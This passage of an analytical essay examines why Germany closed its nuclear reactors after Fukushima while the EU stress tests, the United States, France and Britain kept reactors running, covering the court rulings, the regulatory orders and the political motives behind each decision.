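The RSK had assessed the plants' safety margins, but no such assessment could have shown the government how much margin was enough. The Ethics Commission answered that question clearly, and Merkel said she would use its answer as a guideline.

Merkel had also framed the commission's question in a way that took the phase-out for granted. According to *A new energy era begins*, she wanted the commission to tell her how to complete it "with a sense of proportion". Supporters of nuclear power complained that she had set up the commission to legitimize a decision already made, and Hoffman and Durlak think there is probably some truth in this. They also point out that the RSK's report was much like the official reviews in the United States and France, which recommended improvements but no closures. They argue that Germany would have done the same as those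 countries if engineering had decided the matter.

### The law of August 2011

Merkel received the commission's report on 30 May and announced the same day that the oldest reactors would not restart. Her cabinet approved a draft law on 6 June, and the Bundestag passed it on 30 June by 513 votes to 79, the broadest support for any law on nuclear policy in a generation. Kersten and colleagues note that most of the votes against came from the Left Party, while the Greens voted in favour with six abstentions.

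The law took effect on 6 August 2011. It cancelled the 2010 extension and restored the 2002 allowances. The eight reactors lost their right to generate power, and each of the other nine received a closing date, the last at the end of 2022. These fixed dates were the main difference from the 2002 law, under which an owner could keep a reactor open longer by running it less. The dates later became the main issue in court.

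### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is electoral. Merkel reversed her policy 13 days before a state election that her party was in danger of losing and in which nuclear power was a central issue. German newspapers kept linking the accident to the country's own plants. Hoffman and Durlak cite a study by Kepplinger and Lemke that counted 211 articles about German plants in the German press in the weeks around the accident, against 50 about French plants in the French press. The election explains the hurry well, but not why the government went further after the loss or why almost every party voted for the law three months later.

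In the same volume, the historian Frank Uekoetter offers a longer-term explanation, describing the 2011 law as the last step in a long farewell to nuclear power. Germany had built its reactors between the late 1960s and the 1980s, and nuclear power had been in decline for more than three decades because of outside protest and growing doubt within the industry. He still thinks Merkel would not have changed course without Fukushima, which he calls an accelerator. That fits the record, since the anti-nuclear movement was strong enough to make an exit popular but had failed to prevent the extension only months earlier.

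Merkel and others may also have sincerely revised their view of the risk. She called the accident a watershed for her personally. A core melt in a wealthy, technically advanced country is evidence about nuclear power in general, and a reasonable person could have raised their estimate of the danger. But that evidence would have counted against all 17 German reactors. The government acted on the seven oldest after three days, before anyone had examined them, and the examination did not single them out. A change of mind may explain why Merkel wanted to leave nuclear power, but it does not explain why the seven oldest reactors closed first.

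The last explanation is that Germany had a substitute. Renewables supplied 17 per cent of its electricity at the time of the accident, up from 5 per cent in 1990, and Hoffman and Durlak argue that a strong renewables industry was eager to replace nuclear power. They show that the industry had grown, but not that it influenced the decision. Nuclear power supplied about a quarter of German electricity, more than all renewables together, so renewables would have to grow further to replace it. The prospect of a substitute still mattered, because the Ethics Commission's two sides could agree only if a less risky alternative existed.

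Hoffman and Durlak also emphasize old political and cultural ties between Germany and Japan. Green leaders did stress that Japan was a high-tech country, but a French politician could have made the same point, so the ties seem the weakest part of Hoffman and Durlak's account.

The explanations are compatible. The election determined the speed of the decision, and the law of 2002 gave Merkel a policy that her opponents had written and could hardly vote against. The closures fit the definition of contagion closely because nothing in the eight reactors had changed, the RSK had found no urgent reason to close them, and the Ethics Commission had said outright that the risks were the same as before.

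### The courts and the compensation

The German companies complied, as Chubu Electric had at Hamaoka, but RWE, the owner of Biblis, then sued. In February 2013 the higher administrative court in Hesse ruled that the March 2011 closure order was unlawful. Power Magazine reported that the ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing and had exceeded its discretion. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed the state's appeal within a year. According to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*, the states had carried out the orders without reference to independent regulatory advice on the plants' safety.

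Although German courts found the Biblis order illegal, EnBW, which owned Neckarwestheim 1 and Philippsburg 1, then lost its own claim for €261 million. It had voiced doubts about the moratorium in April 2011 but announced that it would not go to court. The judges held that it should have used every legal means immediately, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*.

The 2011 law held up better in court. E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it in December 2016. The companies argued that the state had expropriated them, but the judges held that an expropriation requires the state or someone else to acquire the property, and nobody had. They also allowed the government to cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the lost years, because the extension had been a political concession and the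 companies had had only three months to rely on it.

According to the headnotes to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the legislature could use the accident as an occasion to speed up the phase-out "even without any new findings as to dangers" in the German plants. The court reasoned that for a high-risk technology that depends on public acceptance, an event may matter even if it only makes people more aware of the risk. It declined to say how far this goes in general. But under German constitutional law, public alarm about a foreign accident can be part of the reason for closing domestic plants, at least for nuclear power.

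The state also has to pay for some of the consequences. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court found two violations of the right to property. The first was that the fixed closure dates would stop RWE and Vattenfall from using up their 2002 allowances in their own plants. Those allowances deserved more protection than the extra years of 2010, because the allowances were compensation for the original phase-out. The second was the lack of a settlement for money that owners had invested in their plants between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011, when the law encouraged them to expect longer lifetimes.

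Parliament had until June 2018 to repair the law, but its amendment failed to do so, according to the Federal Constitutional Court (2020). In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion, which ended the dispute without changing the closing dates (Clean Energy Wire, *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*). Vattenfall was to receive about €1.42 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million (DW, *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*). The payments covered only the losses that the court had recognized, not the cost of the phase-out to the country as a whole.

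Six reactors were still running in 2021. Grohnde, Gundremmingen C and Brokdorf closed at the end of that year. The other three were due to close a year later, but the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine reopened the debate, and parliament let them run through one more winter. Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, all pressurised water reactors, shut down on 15 April 2023.

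## What did the European stress tests ask of reactors of every design?

In 2011, fourteen EU member states ran nuclear reactors. Each was responsible for the safety of its own, and no EU institution could order a plant to close. On 25 March 2011, the heads of government, meeting as the European Council, asked for a review of every nuclear plant in the EU, which they called a stress test. Germany's oldest reactors were off at the time under the moratorium, but the EU's other reactors kept running during the review.

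The Council asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, and ENSREG, a group of the national nuclear regulators and the Commission, to design the test. WENRA, an association of western European regulators, wrote a draft in April. ENSREG and the Commission agreed on the final version on 24 May, according to ENSREG's *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012).

### One test for many designs

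Most of the EU's reactors were PWRs, but the EU also had BWRs, British gas-cooled reactors and two heavy-water reactors in Romania. Many of the PWRs in central and eastern Europe were Soviet designs. Regulators in fourteen countries had licensed these reactors under different national rules, so checking each reactor against its own country's rules would have meant fourteen different tests.

ENSREG asked about what every reactor must do, whatever its design: stop the chain reaction, cool the fuel and keep the radioactivity in. Operators had to report on three topics.

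- Natural hazards: earthquakes, floods and extreme weather.
- Lost systems: the loss of electrical power, the loss of the ultimate heat sink (the sea, river or air that finally takes away the reactor's heat), and both together.
- Severe accident management: what staff would do once the fuel was at risk or already damaged, including how they would deal with hydrogen and pressure in the containment.

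When the tests considered the loss of a system, operators had to assume the failure regardless of its cause or likelihood. In ordinary safety analysis, by contrast, a designer can leave out an event by showing that it is rare enough.

For natural hazards, the peer reviewers used an earthquake or flood that recurs about once in 10,000 years as a common benchmark. ENSREG also wanted to know what would happen in more severe events, so operators were supposed to raise the assumed flood level step by step and note where equipment began to fail. A cliff edge is a point where slightly worse conditions cause sudden failure. For example, water just below the top of a dike does little harm, but a few centimetres more can flood the plant.

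### Operators, regulators and foreign reviewers

Operators first assessed their own plants and reported by 31 October 2011. National regulators then reviewed these reports, could impose further requirements, and submitted national reports by the end of December. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, added its own findings to those of the operators, according to its *National Final Report on European Council "Stress Tests"* (2011).

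In the third stage, which ran from January to April 2012, experts reviewed the national reports of countries other than their own. Switzerland, Ukraine and Lithuania, which was dismantling its reactors, also took part, so there were 17 reports. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries sent in over 2,000 written questions. They then met in Luxembourg for two weeks, where each regulator had to present its report and answer the questions. In March, a team of eight visited each country for three or four days and saw one plant.

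The reviewers could visit only a minority of the plants. By October 2012 they had visited 23 sites, after a second round of visits in September requested by the energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger. They mostly checked whether each regulator had done its work in the agreed way. ENSREG acknowledged that the exercise could not replace the regulators' own, more detailed work.

### What a plant had to report about a blackout

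Station blackout was the most direct test of what had gone wrong at Fukushima. *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011), the version issued by the Belgian nuclear regulator, FANC, sets out the steps.

The stress tests required each operator to assume that the reactor started in the least favourable state it was allowed to be in, and that any event that could disable several reactors on a site did so. The operator also had to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site by road, rail or water for 72 hours, and that light portable equipment could arrive only after 24. It then had to assume the loss of the grid and work out how long the generators could run on the fuel stored at the plant. Next it had to assume that the ordinary backup generators failed too, and then any extra backup of a different kind.

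For each blackout, the operator reported how long the batteries would last and how long the plant could hold out before severe fuel damage became unavoidable. For water-cooled reactors, this meant reporting when the water would fall to the top of the core and when the hot fuel tubes would begin to react rapidly with steam. The operator also listed steps staff could take, such as borrowing equipment from another reactor or connecting the plant to a nearby hydroelectric station. It had to say how long each would take and whether people with the right skills would be there.

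Comparing these times shows where the cliff edge is. Suppose a plant cools its core with a steam-driven pump that needs battery power for control, and the batteries last eight hours. Little happens in the first eight hours, but soon after that the pump stops and the core begins to heat up. If the crew needs ten hours to connect a mobile generator, the plant has a two-hour gap. The operator could close it by installing larger batteries, switching off less important equipment to save power, or keeping the generator closer.

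Measuring in hours allowed ENSREG to compare very different reactor designs. The table shows how long each would take to reach core heat-up, when fuel damage may begin, if nobody did anything.

| Design | Time from blackout to core heat-up |
|---|---|
| Advanced gas-cooled reactor | more than 10 hours |
| Small PWR | about 10 hours |
| Large PWR | 1–4 hours |
| Some BWRs | 30–40 minutes |

Gas-cooled reactors do well because their heavy graphite cores heat up slowly. Small PWRs produce less heat and often have a lot of water in their steam generators for their size.

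The figures are only roughly comparable. Operators used cautious assumptions, some more so than others, and countries defined a station blackout differently. The times also exclude any action by staff. A PWR with diesel-driven pumps feeding its steam generators could last more than 72 hours, but one that is open for refuelling a few days after shutdown may have only one to three hours.

The BWRs with the shortest times were Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden. The European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012) explains that their core cooling depends on electric pumps. They lacked the steam-driven pumps that had delayed the meltdowns in Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi. A comparison by reactor type alone would have missed this weakness, because the wrecked reactors were also BWRs. The owner of Olkiluoto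 planned to install diesel-driven fire pumps that could inject water into the reactor independently. It was also considering replacing all eight emergency generators with ones that could be cooled by air as well as by water, and adding a ninth in a separate, flood-protected building.

### The results

The European Commission reported to the Council and the European Parliament on 4 October 2012. Its *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) counts 132 reactors in operation at 58 sites. The tests also covered 13 EU reactors that had closed since testing began, 15 reactors in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland, which is one reason other counts differ.

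The national regulators found no technical reason to shut down any plant. But practically all plants needed improvements, and the regulators and reviewers identified hundreds of improvements to make. Four reactors in two countries, presumably the Nordic BWRs, would have had less than an hour to restore power or cooling if they lost it. Ten reactors had no instruments on site to measure earthquakes. Only four countries had extra safety systems that were fully independent of the normal ones and protected against outside events. At most sites with several reactors, the designers had never considered an accident affecting every reactor at once.

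In many cases, operators had still not put in place safety measures that regulators around the world had agreed on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. For example, the Commission recommended filtered vents for every containment, but Hungary and Slovakia had no plans to install them.

Countries protected their plants against floods of different severity. The Belgian plant at Tihange was protected only against a flood that recurs about once in 400 years, though its owner planned to raise this to once in 10,000 years. France based its flood protection on an event that recurs once in 1,000 years, with a margin added, and argued that for most sites nobody could calculate a rarer flood with enough confidence. Very few countries looked for cliff edges in the way that ENSREG had asked. Nearly half of the 17 countries had not properly calculated how much stronger an earthquake their plants could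 survive, and said only that there was a margin. These were the weakest answers in the tests, although Fukushima had raised this question more directly than any other. ENSREG thought the short deadline might explain the missing calculations.

The Commission estimated that the improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor and €10 billion to €25 billion in total. It based these figures on estimates by the French regulator, which oversees more than a third of the EU's reactors, and wrote that the national action plans would have to confirm them. France has only PWRs, built in large standard series, so its costs may be a poor guide to those of a Finnish BWR or a British gas-cooled reactor. Multiplying the range per reactor by 132 reactors gives about €4 billion to €26 billion, so the Commission must have assumed that few would cost close to the minimum. Even the upper figure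 per reactor is well below what owners in Japan have paid.

### What the critics said was missing

The Commission's press release of 25 May 2011 promised that the tests would cover aircraft crashes and terrorist attacks as well as natural hazards, but they mostly left out the crashes and attacks. Greenpeace (2021) argues that the regulators had narrowed the Council's mandate within two months. The tests also excluded ageing and design faults, according to Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012). In Greens/EFA's *Nuclear stress tests* (2012), Rebecca Harms, who led the Greens in the European Parliament, called the exercise a "charade", objecting to the omission of ageing, terrorism and human error and to the lack of any proposal to close unsafe reactors.

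Governments had set up a separate group of security experts to deal with terrorism, and ENSREG's *Nuclear safety stress tests* notes that security is outside ENSREG's remit. But that group reviewed each country's methods, not individual plants, so nobody at the European level tested a particular reactor against an attack. Belgium and Germany did include terrorism in their national reviews.

ENSREG and the European Commission replied in *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012) that the work on lost power and cooling also gives valuable insight into aircraft crashes. This is partly fair, because operators had to assume those losses whatever the cause. But that work does not address a direct hit on a containment or a fuel pool, or burning kerosene. The Commission conceded that the safety and security reviews together had not answered every relevant question about aircraft.

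The criticism about ageing seems the strongest to me. A stress test relies on the operator's understanding of the plant and examines what happens when outside help fails, so it cannot find a hidden flaw in the steel. In the summer of 2012, a few months after the peer review, inspectors found flaws in the reactor vessel of Doel 3 in Belgium during an ordinary inspection. The Commission cited Doel as a reason to keep checking plants with modern techniques, and recommended that regulators look at ageing in their future reviews. The tests covered human error mainly through the procedures and training for severe accidents, yet the Commission attributed the underestimate of the tsunami in Japan mostly to human and organisational factors.

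Wenisch and Becker, who wrote the 2012 review for Greenpeace, also complained that the tests had no pass or fail criteria and that the people carrying them out were partial. Most of the reviewers were regulators, and participants at a public meeting in January 2012 also questioned their independence. In its defence, ENSREG could cite the ban on reviewing one's own country and the presence on its board of an Austrian, whose country has no nuclear power plants. The critics were right about the criteria, because ENSREG set no minimum number of hours that a reactor had to survive, and the Commission had no legal power to judge whether a plant should close. The finding that no plant needed to shut down was therefore the judgement of the regulators who had licensed those plants. It may well have been correct, but the test alone could not have produced a different result.

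The regulators were more positive. *Approval of the report on the results of stress tests* (2012), from the French authority ASN, described the exercise as a major step towards harmonizing and improving nuclear safety. The exercise did at least make national reports on every plant in the EU publicly available in English, so a regulator in one country could see what another had required.

### Action plans and the 2014 directive

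Harms also complained that there were no real proposals for follow-up. ENSREG had already agreed on an action plan in July 2012, under which each country would publish its own plan with a timetable by the end of the year. Other countries would review these plans at a workshop in April 2013, according to NS Energy. The Commission wanted the vast majority of the improvements done by 2015.

It had no means of enforcing the 2015 target, because monitoring was up to the member states. ENSREG and the Commission had predicted that full implementation would take a long time. France did not issue a closure report on its plan until December 2020, and ASN's *Closure report of the stress tests NACP* (2020) mentions modifications still under way. This does not show that France missed the target, which allowed some measures to take longer.

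The Commission also wanted to change the law. The EU's 2009 nuclear safety directive contained little more than general principles and a division of responsibilities. It had no mechanism for agreeing on technical standards and only minimal rules on the independence of regulators, and it provided for peer reviews of national legal frameworks but not of plants. Twelve member states had missed the deadline for putting it into national law.

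Governments adopted an amended directive in July 2014. It strengthened the independence of regulators and requires a safety review of each plant at least every ten years, including a reassessment of external hazards. It also sets a common objective that plants should prevent accidents and, if one happens anyway, avoid a release so early that there is no time to protect people nearby, or so large that protective measures cannot be limited in area or time. The objective applies in full only to plants first licensed for construction after August 2014. For older plants, it is a reference point for reasonably practicable improvements, so the directive does not force them to meet it or close.

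The directive also made peer review permanent. Starting in 2017, the member states have to examine one technical topic together every six years. The regulators chose ageing for the first round.

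## Why did the United States, France and Britain keep their reactors running?

Outside Japan, the United States had the most obvious reason to worry about its own reactors. Of its 104 units, 23 were BWRs with the same Mark I containment as Units 1 to 5 at Fukushima Daiichi. France had no BWRs, but its 58 PWRs came in three standard series and belonged to one company, the state-controlled EDF, so dozens could share the same weakness. Britain had 19 reactors, nearly all gas-cooled, and its government wanted new reactors built.

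The three countries had 181 of the world's 441 reactors, and none of them closed a reactor in 2011 because of the accident. They kept their plants running while they reviewed them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that safety requirements rose almost everywhere after Fukushima, but national policies on nuclear power diverged. It is harder to tell whether officials kept the reactors on because they had checked them or because nobody had a strong enough reason to turn them off.

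### The American task force

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors, and its five commissioners decide policy by vote. The day before the earthquake, they approved a 20-year licence extension for Vermont Yankee, a Mark I plant that the state senate had voted to close. They did not reopen the case after the meltdowns, and the NRC issued the extension on 21 March 2011, ten days after the earthquake.

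Two days later the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, ordered a review, which six senior staff members had about three months to complete. Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011), in *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, judged that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and that continued operation posed no "imminent risk". They based this on existing rules about blackouts, fires and explosions, and on the equipment plants already had. But they called the rules a patchwork. Binding regulations covered the events that plants were designed to withstand and a few worse ones, but for accidents in which fuel melts, the NRC relied largely on measures that the industry had adopted voluntarily.

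The task force made 12 recommendations. It wanted owners to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards, prepare for long blackouts that hit several reactors at once, and install reliable vents in BWRs with Mark I or Mark II containments. It also wanted the NRC to stop accepting voluntary measures in place of rules. It compared the accident with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the NRC had imposed new security requirements although it knew of no imminent threat to any plant. By this reasoning, an event elsewhere can justify a higher standard for every reactor even if the reactors are safe enough to run until they meet it.

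The task force kept to changes with a clear link to Fukushima. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC had ordered some general improvements that added little safety, and it later withdrew them.

### What the commissioners accepted

The commissioners received the report in July 2011. In his vote, published in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011), Jaczko complained that most of his colleagues accepted the finding of no imminent risk without scrutiny but wanted more analysis of every recommendation. He called the finding the most profound statement in the report and said the commissioners should challenge it as vigorously as they challenged the recommendations.

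The other votes largely support his claim. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki wrote that the views of six staff members were not enough for her to accept or reject the recommendations, yet she treated their finding on continued operation as a reassurance to the public. William Magwood wrote that the review "verifies" that there were no imminent threats. Both had procedural reasons for caution, since the task force had worked without input from the agency's outside advisers or the public, but those reasons applied equally to the reassuring part of the report.

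George Apostolakis, a specialist in risk analysis, made what seems the most important technical point. He noted growing evidence that the designers of Fukushima Daiichi had not properly used the historical record of tsunamis, so the accident had not been extremely improbable. If so, the safety of an American plant depends heavily on whether its flood and earthquake figures are right. The task force had not recalculated those figures, and its second recommendation was that plant owners do so.

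Experienced engineers had judged that there was no imminent risk, but their judgement rested partly on numbers that nobody had rechecked, and there was already some reason to doubt it. Jaczko cited a plant where inspectors had found a serious gap in flood protection. This was almost certainly Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, which the flooded Missouri River surrounded that summer. At another plant, the NRC found a faulty flood analysis only because the owner had submitted an unrelated application.

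Jaczko wanted the commissioners to vote on all 12 of the task force's recommendations within 90 days and the work to be finished by 2016. The commissioners instead asked the staff to rank the recommendations and gave them 18 months to consider the first, a new framework for events beyond a plant's design, according to NucNet's *US regulators seeking action on Japan task force recommendations*. They never adopted that framework as the task force had proposed it.

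### Three orders

On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders. *Order to Modify Licenses with Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) required every plant to prepare for natural events worse than those in its design, and to be able to cool the cores, containments and spent fuel pools of all its reactors at the same time. *Order to Modify Licenses with Regard to Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (2012) required gauges that show the water level in the pools. *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2012) applied only to BWRs with Mark I and Mark II containments.

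The NRC applied general lessons from Fukushima in the first two orders, but in the third it treated the accident as evidence of a defect that some American reactors shared. Jaczko had reported that inspectors found that hardened vents, which were voluntary, varied from plant to plant, and that the industry had not planned for using them in a long blackout. Five of the eight Mark II units had none. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2012) said it would also explore whether other containment designs needed such vents.

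Under its backfit rule, the NRC can normally impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if the gain in safety is substantial and justifies the cost. The NRC does not consider cost if a measure is necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum a plant must meet to keep its licence. According to ANS's *NRC issues first lessons-learned orders*, the commissioners used this exception for the mitigation and vent orders and gave the order on pool gauges an administrative exemption. In a vote published by the NRC (2012), one commissioner described the mitigation order as an extension of the requirements that followed the 2001 attacks.

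If the measures were necessary for adequate protection, plants without them lacked something they needed, yet the NRC gave owners until the end of 2016 to comply. It justified this on the grounds that the danger was not immediate. That position is coherent, but it means the decision to keep the reactors running rested entirely on the finding of no imminent risk.

### Portable equipment and its cost

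The industry responded to the mitigation order with a programme called FLEX. A plant first relies on its installed equipment and batteries. Staff then connect portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and later use heavier equipment from regional centres. By April 2012 companies were ordering the equipment and preparing to hire operators for the centres, according to ENEWSPF's *Industry Developing Guidance on NRC Orders, Ordering FLEX Equipment* (2012). The industry later opened two centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, which are meant to get equipment to any plant within 24 hours.

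FLEX suits a fleet of many designs, because a portable pump can serve a PWR as well as a BWR if the connections fit. It also does not require predicting which hazard will strike, but staff must be able to move and connect equipment in the middle of a disaster. At Fukushima, explosions destroyed the cables and hoses that crews had just laid.

The American nuclear industry estimated that it spent about $4 billion on post-Fukushima safety, or roughly $40 million per reactor. Japanese owners have paid about twenty times as much. American plants did not have to build anything like Japan's sea walls, and many faced no comparable hazard, so the gap does not by itself show that the American response was too weak.

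### The dispute over filters

In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended requiring filters on the vents of all Mark I and Mark II units, at roughly $15 million per unit. The staff's calculation did not show that the benefit justified this cost, because it multiplied the damage from a core melt by a very low probability. The staff argued that the filters were still worth having because they would add a layer of protection if the probability estimates were wrong.

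The commissioners declined to require filters in March 2013. They required vents that would still work after fuel had melted and asked the staff to study filtering through a slower rulemaking, which the commissioners dropped in 2015. The industry had argued that spraying water inside the containment would trap much of the radioactivity more cheaply. Japan's regulator had said that no BWR would restart without filtered vents, so the same General Electric design needs a filter to run in Japan but not in the United States.

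Industry influence can explain this result, since the owners opposed the filters and won. So can the backfit rule, which requires the NRC to compare costs and benefits when adequate protection is not at stake. The two explanations are hard to separate. But a calculation based on low accident probabilities was a poor way to settle a question raised by Fukushima, where the plant's designers had underestimated the hazard.

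### Vogtle and the rule of 2019

On 9 February 2012 the NRC voted four to one to approve two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, its first construction approval since 1978. Jaczko dissented because the licence did not bind the owner to make the post-Fukushima changes before the reactors started, and he said he could not vote "as if Fukushima had never happened". The majority thought the NRC could apply new requirements to Vogtle later, as it would for any other plant. They were legally right, but the changes would have been easier to make before the reactors were built.

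The orders were meant to last until a permanent rule replaced them. In 2015 the commissioners removed a requirement for severe accident guidelines from the draft rule, so those guidelines stayed voluntary, against the task force's advice. By then owners had recalculated their plants' hazards, and at most plants they had found at least one kind of flood larger than the design allowed for. The staff's final draft would have required owners to protect their FLEX equipment against the recalculated hazards.

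In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority held that the NRC could deal with each plant individually under its existing powers, and many plants had already made changes. The dissenters objected that owners could now legally protect emergency equipment against only the old figures. Of the American decisions, this one is the hardest to describe as a judgement on evidence, because the NRC had asked for the evidence after Fukushima, received it, and then chose not to require every plant to act on it.

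### France's hardened core

France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. On 23 March 2011 Prime Minister François Fillon asked the nuclear safety authority, ASN, to review the country's plants. ASN ran these "complementary safety assessments" together with the European stress tests, but also covered other nuclear installations, including fuel factories and research reactors, and the industry's use of subcontractors.

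In January 2012 ASN concluded that none of the installations it had examined needed to shut down immediately, but that their continued operation required stronger protection against extreme events as soon as possible. It required a "hardened core" at every plant, without asking EDF to show that such an event was likely at a particular site. The hardened core is a small set of equipment that must survive earthquakes and floods well beyond the original design. It is meant to prevent a meltdown or limit its progress, avoid massive radioactive releases, and let staff keep managing the emergency.

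For each reactor this meant an additional diesel generator in its own reinforced building and a water supply that would last through the emergency. Each site also needed a bunkered control centre. EDF set up a rapid response force of about 300 people, based at four plants, who can bring pumps, generators and fuel to any French site within 24 hours. France combined portable equipment like the Americans' with expensive permanent additions. EDF initially estimated the cost at about €10 billion, part of which it had already planned to spend. The generators were late, and ASN moved the deadline from 2018 to 2020.

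Standardization helped because EDF could develop one solution and repeat it many times. But it also meant that if ASN had found a common flaw serious enough to require closure, France could have lost most of its electricity, which no regulator could have ignored. This dependence on nuclear power explains why no large party proposed a German-style halt, though not why ASN's engineers found no such flaw. President Nicolas Sarkozy defended nuclear power within weeks of the accident.

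In December 1999 a storm pushed water over the dikes at the Blayais plant, near Bordeaux, and flooded rooms that held safety pumps. France then revised its flood standards, more than a decade before Fukushima. TEPCO could have learned the same lesson from that flood.

### The 50 per cent target

The accident did influence French energy policy, though more slowly. In November 2011 the Socialists, then in opposition, made an election pact with the Greens that included closing 24 reactors by 2025. The Socialist presidential candidate, François Hollande, made a narrower promise to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from 75 to 50 per cent by 2025 and to close Fessenheim, the oldest plant. He won in May 2012. Parliament adopted the 50 per cent target in July 2015, together with a cap on total nuclear capacity.

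ASN had found no safety reason for the 50 per cent target or for closing Fessenheim. In July 2011 it said that Fessenheim 1 could run for another ten years if EDF strengthened the concrete base beneath the reactor. Fessenheim's two PWRs closed in 2020, after parliament had moved the target to 2035.

The French target also fits the pattern of political contagion, though the case is weaker than for the German closures. The Greens had wanted closures long before 2011, and Fukushima strengthened their demand when the Socialists needed their support. Unlike Germany, France had no phase-out already in law, so the pact produced only a percentage and a distant date, and governments could postpone both.

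### The British chief inspector's reasoning

On 14 March 2011 Britain's energy secretary, Chris Huhne, asked Mike Weightman, the chief inspector of nuclear installations, what the country should learn from the accident. Weightman published an interim report in May and a final one in the autumn. In *Japanese earthquake and tsunami*, Weightman (2011) saw no reason to curtail the operation of nuclear plants.

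He gave three reasons. First, the earthquake and the 14 m tsunami were far beyond the most extreme natural events expected in Britain. Second, Britain had no BWRs. Its gas-cooled reactors give operators more time after a loss of cooling, and their fuel does not produce large amounts of hydrogen when it overheats. Third, he thought British regulation was better. Operators must reassess each plant at least every ten years and submit the review to the regulator, whereas Japanese operators had long done this voluntarily.

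The argument about the reactors is strong for 18 of the 19, and the European tests later supported it. The argument about the hazard is weaker than it looks. Britain will not have a magnitude 9 earthquake, but a plant can flood without one, and the Japanese error was to trust an estimate that was too low. Weightman asked the industry to review its flood studies and plant layouts, and he told his own office to re-examine cliff-edge effects.

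Weightman's most urgent concern was the old fuel ponds and waste silos at Sellafield, in north-west England, which do not meet modern standards. Nobody can switch them off, and the waste has to stay in them until workers can remove it. He thought the accident strengthened the case for emptying them "with utmost vigour and determination".

Critics could most easily attack the report's timing. The interim version appeared before Weightman led an international fact-finding mission to Japan, and he acknowledged that "the full facts are not clear", according to Engineer Live's *Japanese nuclear crisis*. In Greenpeace's *Weightman report* (2011), the campaigner Louise Hutchins said that even the final version looked rushed and was designed to get new plants approved. The mission gave Weightman more information before the final report, and he kept his conclusion. That conclusion may already have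 been right in May, since the facts about British reactors did not depend on what had happened in Unit 2.

### A commitment that came first

Weightman wrote that nuclear policy was outside his remit. Huhne nevertheless moved directly from the safety finding to policy in his reply, *Japanese earthquake and tsunami* (2011). He saw no reason to change the government's position that nuclear power should be part of the energy mix if it received no more subsidy than other low-carbon sources.

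All the large parties supported that position. The previous Labour government had promoted new reactors, and so did the Conservatives, who led the coalition in office in 2011. Huhne's party, the Liberal Democrats, had opposed nuclear power at the 2010 election but accepted new plants in the coalition agreement as the junior partner. In July 2011 the House of Commons approved the policy on new nuclear plants by 267 votes to 14, less than three weeks after the Bundestag had voted to close Germany's reactors.

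Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka (2013), in *Climate policies after Fukushima*, compared Britain with Germany and Japan and called the British case "the dog that did not bark". In a poll in summer 2011, 36 per cent supported new reactors and 28 per cent opposed them. Environmental groups were campaigning mainly against coal and oil, and towns with nuclear plants generally wanted the jobs. Politicians also worried about a shortage of generating capacity around 2015, as old coal and nuclear stations closed.

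The German phase-out still affected British plans for new reactors, although British policy had not changed. In March 2012 RWE and E.ON, two German utilities facing the phase-out, gave up their joint plan to build reactors in Britain.

### The emails

Emails that the British government released under freedom of information law show how officials tried to protect that policy. According to The Ferret's *Revealed*, a business department official wrote to nuclear companies on 13 March, two days after the earthquake. The official claimed that the reactor "has been protected", although fuel had already melted in Unit 1, and offered to use the companies' comments in ministers' briefings. Another passage reads, "We need to ensure the anti-nuclear chaps and chapesses do not gain ground." In April officials invited the industry to a meeting about a joint communications strategy.

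The government replied that it made sense to share information with companies that ran nuclear sites, and a source at the energy department said the official was junior and had no influence on ministers. Both points may be true. The emails show officials and companies coordinating what they told the public, but not anyone influencing Weightman's technical findings.

Weightman's office cleared the text of a statement on new reactor designs with the industry before publishing it on 5 April. The office may have wanted to check facts, but clearing the text this way is hard to reconcile with Weightman's argument that British regulation was independent of the industry. He did recommend that the law require his office to be open about its decisions, so that the public could see its independence.

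### Judgement or default

France depended on nuclear power more than the other four countries did, but dependence does not explain much about the others' decisions. Skea and colleagues put the nuclear share of electricity in 2009 at 21 per cent in Britain, 27 per cent in Germany and 30 per cent in Japan. In the United States it was about 20 per cent. Britain and the United States kept their reactors running, while Germany and Japan shut theirs down despite depending on them more.

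Safety findings were also similar in countries that shut reactors down and countries that did not. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission saw no urgent need for closures, and Japan's ministers said that the reactors they were keeping offline were safe under the law. The countries differed in whether their governments treated such findings as enough reason to keep reactors running. In the United States and Britain, no party that wanted closures had a real chance of deciding national policy. The French Greens had enough influence to obtain a reduction target but not a shutdown, while in Germany Merkel's party was about to lose a state government to the Greens.

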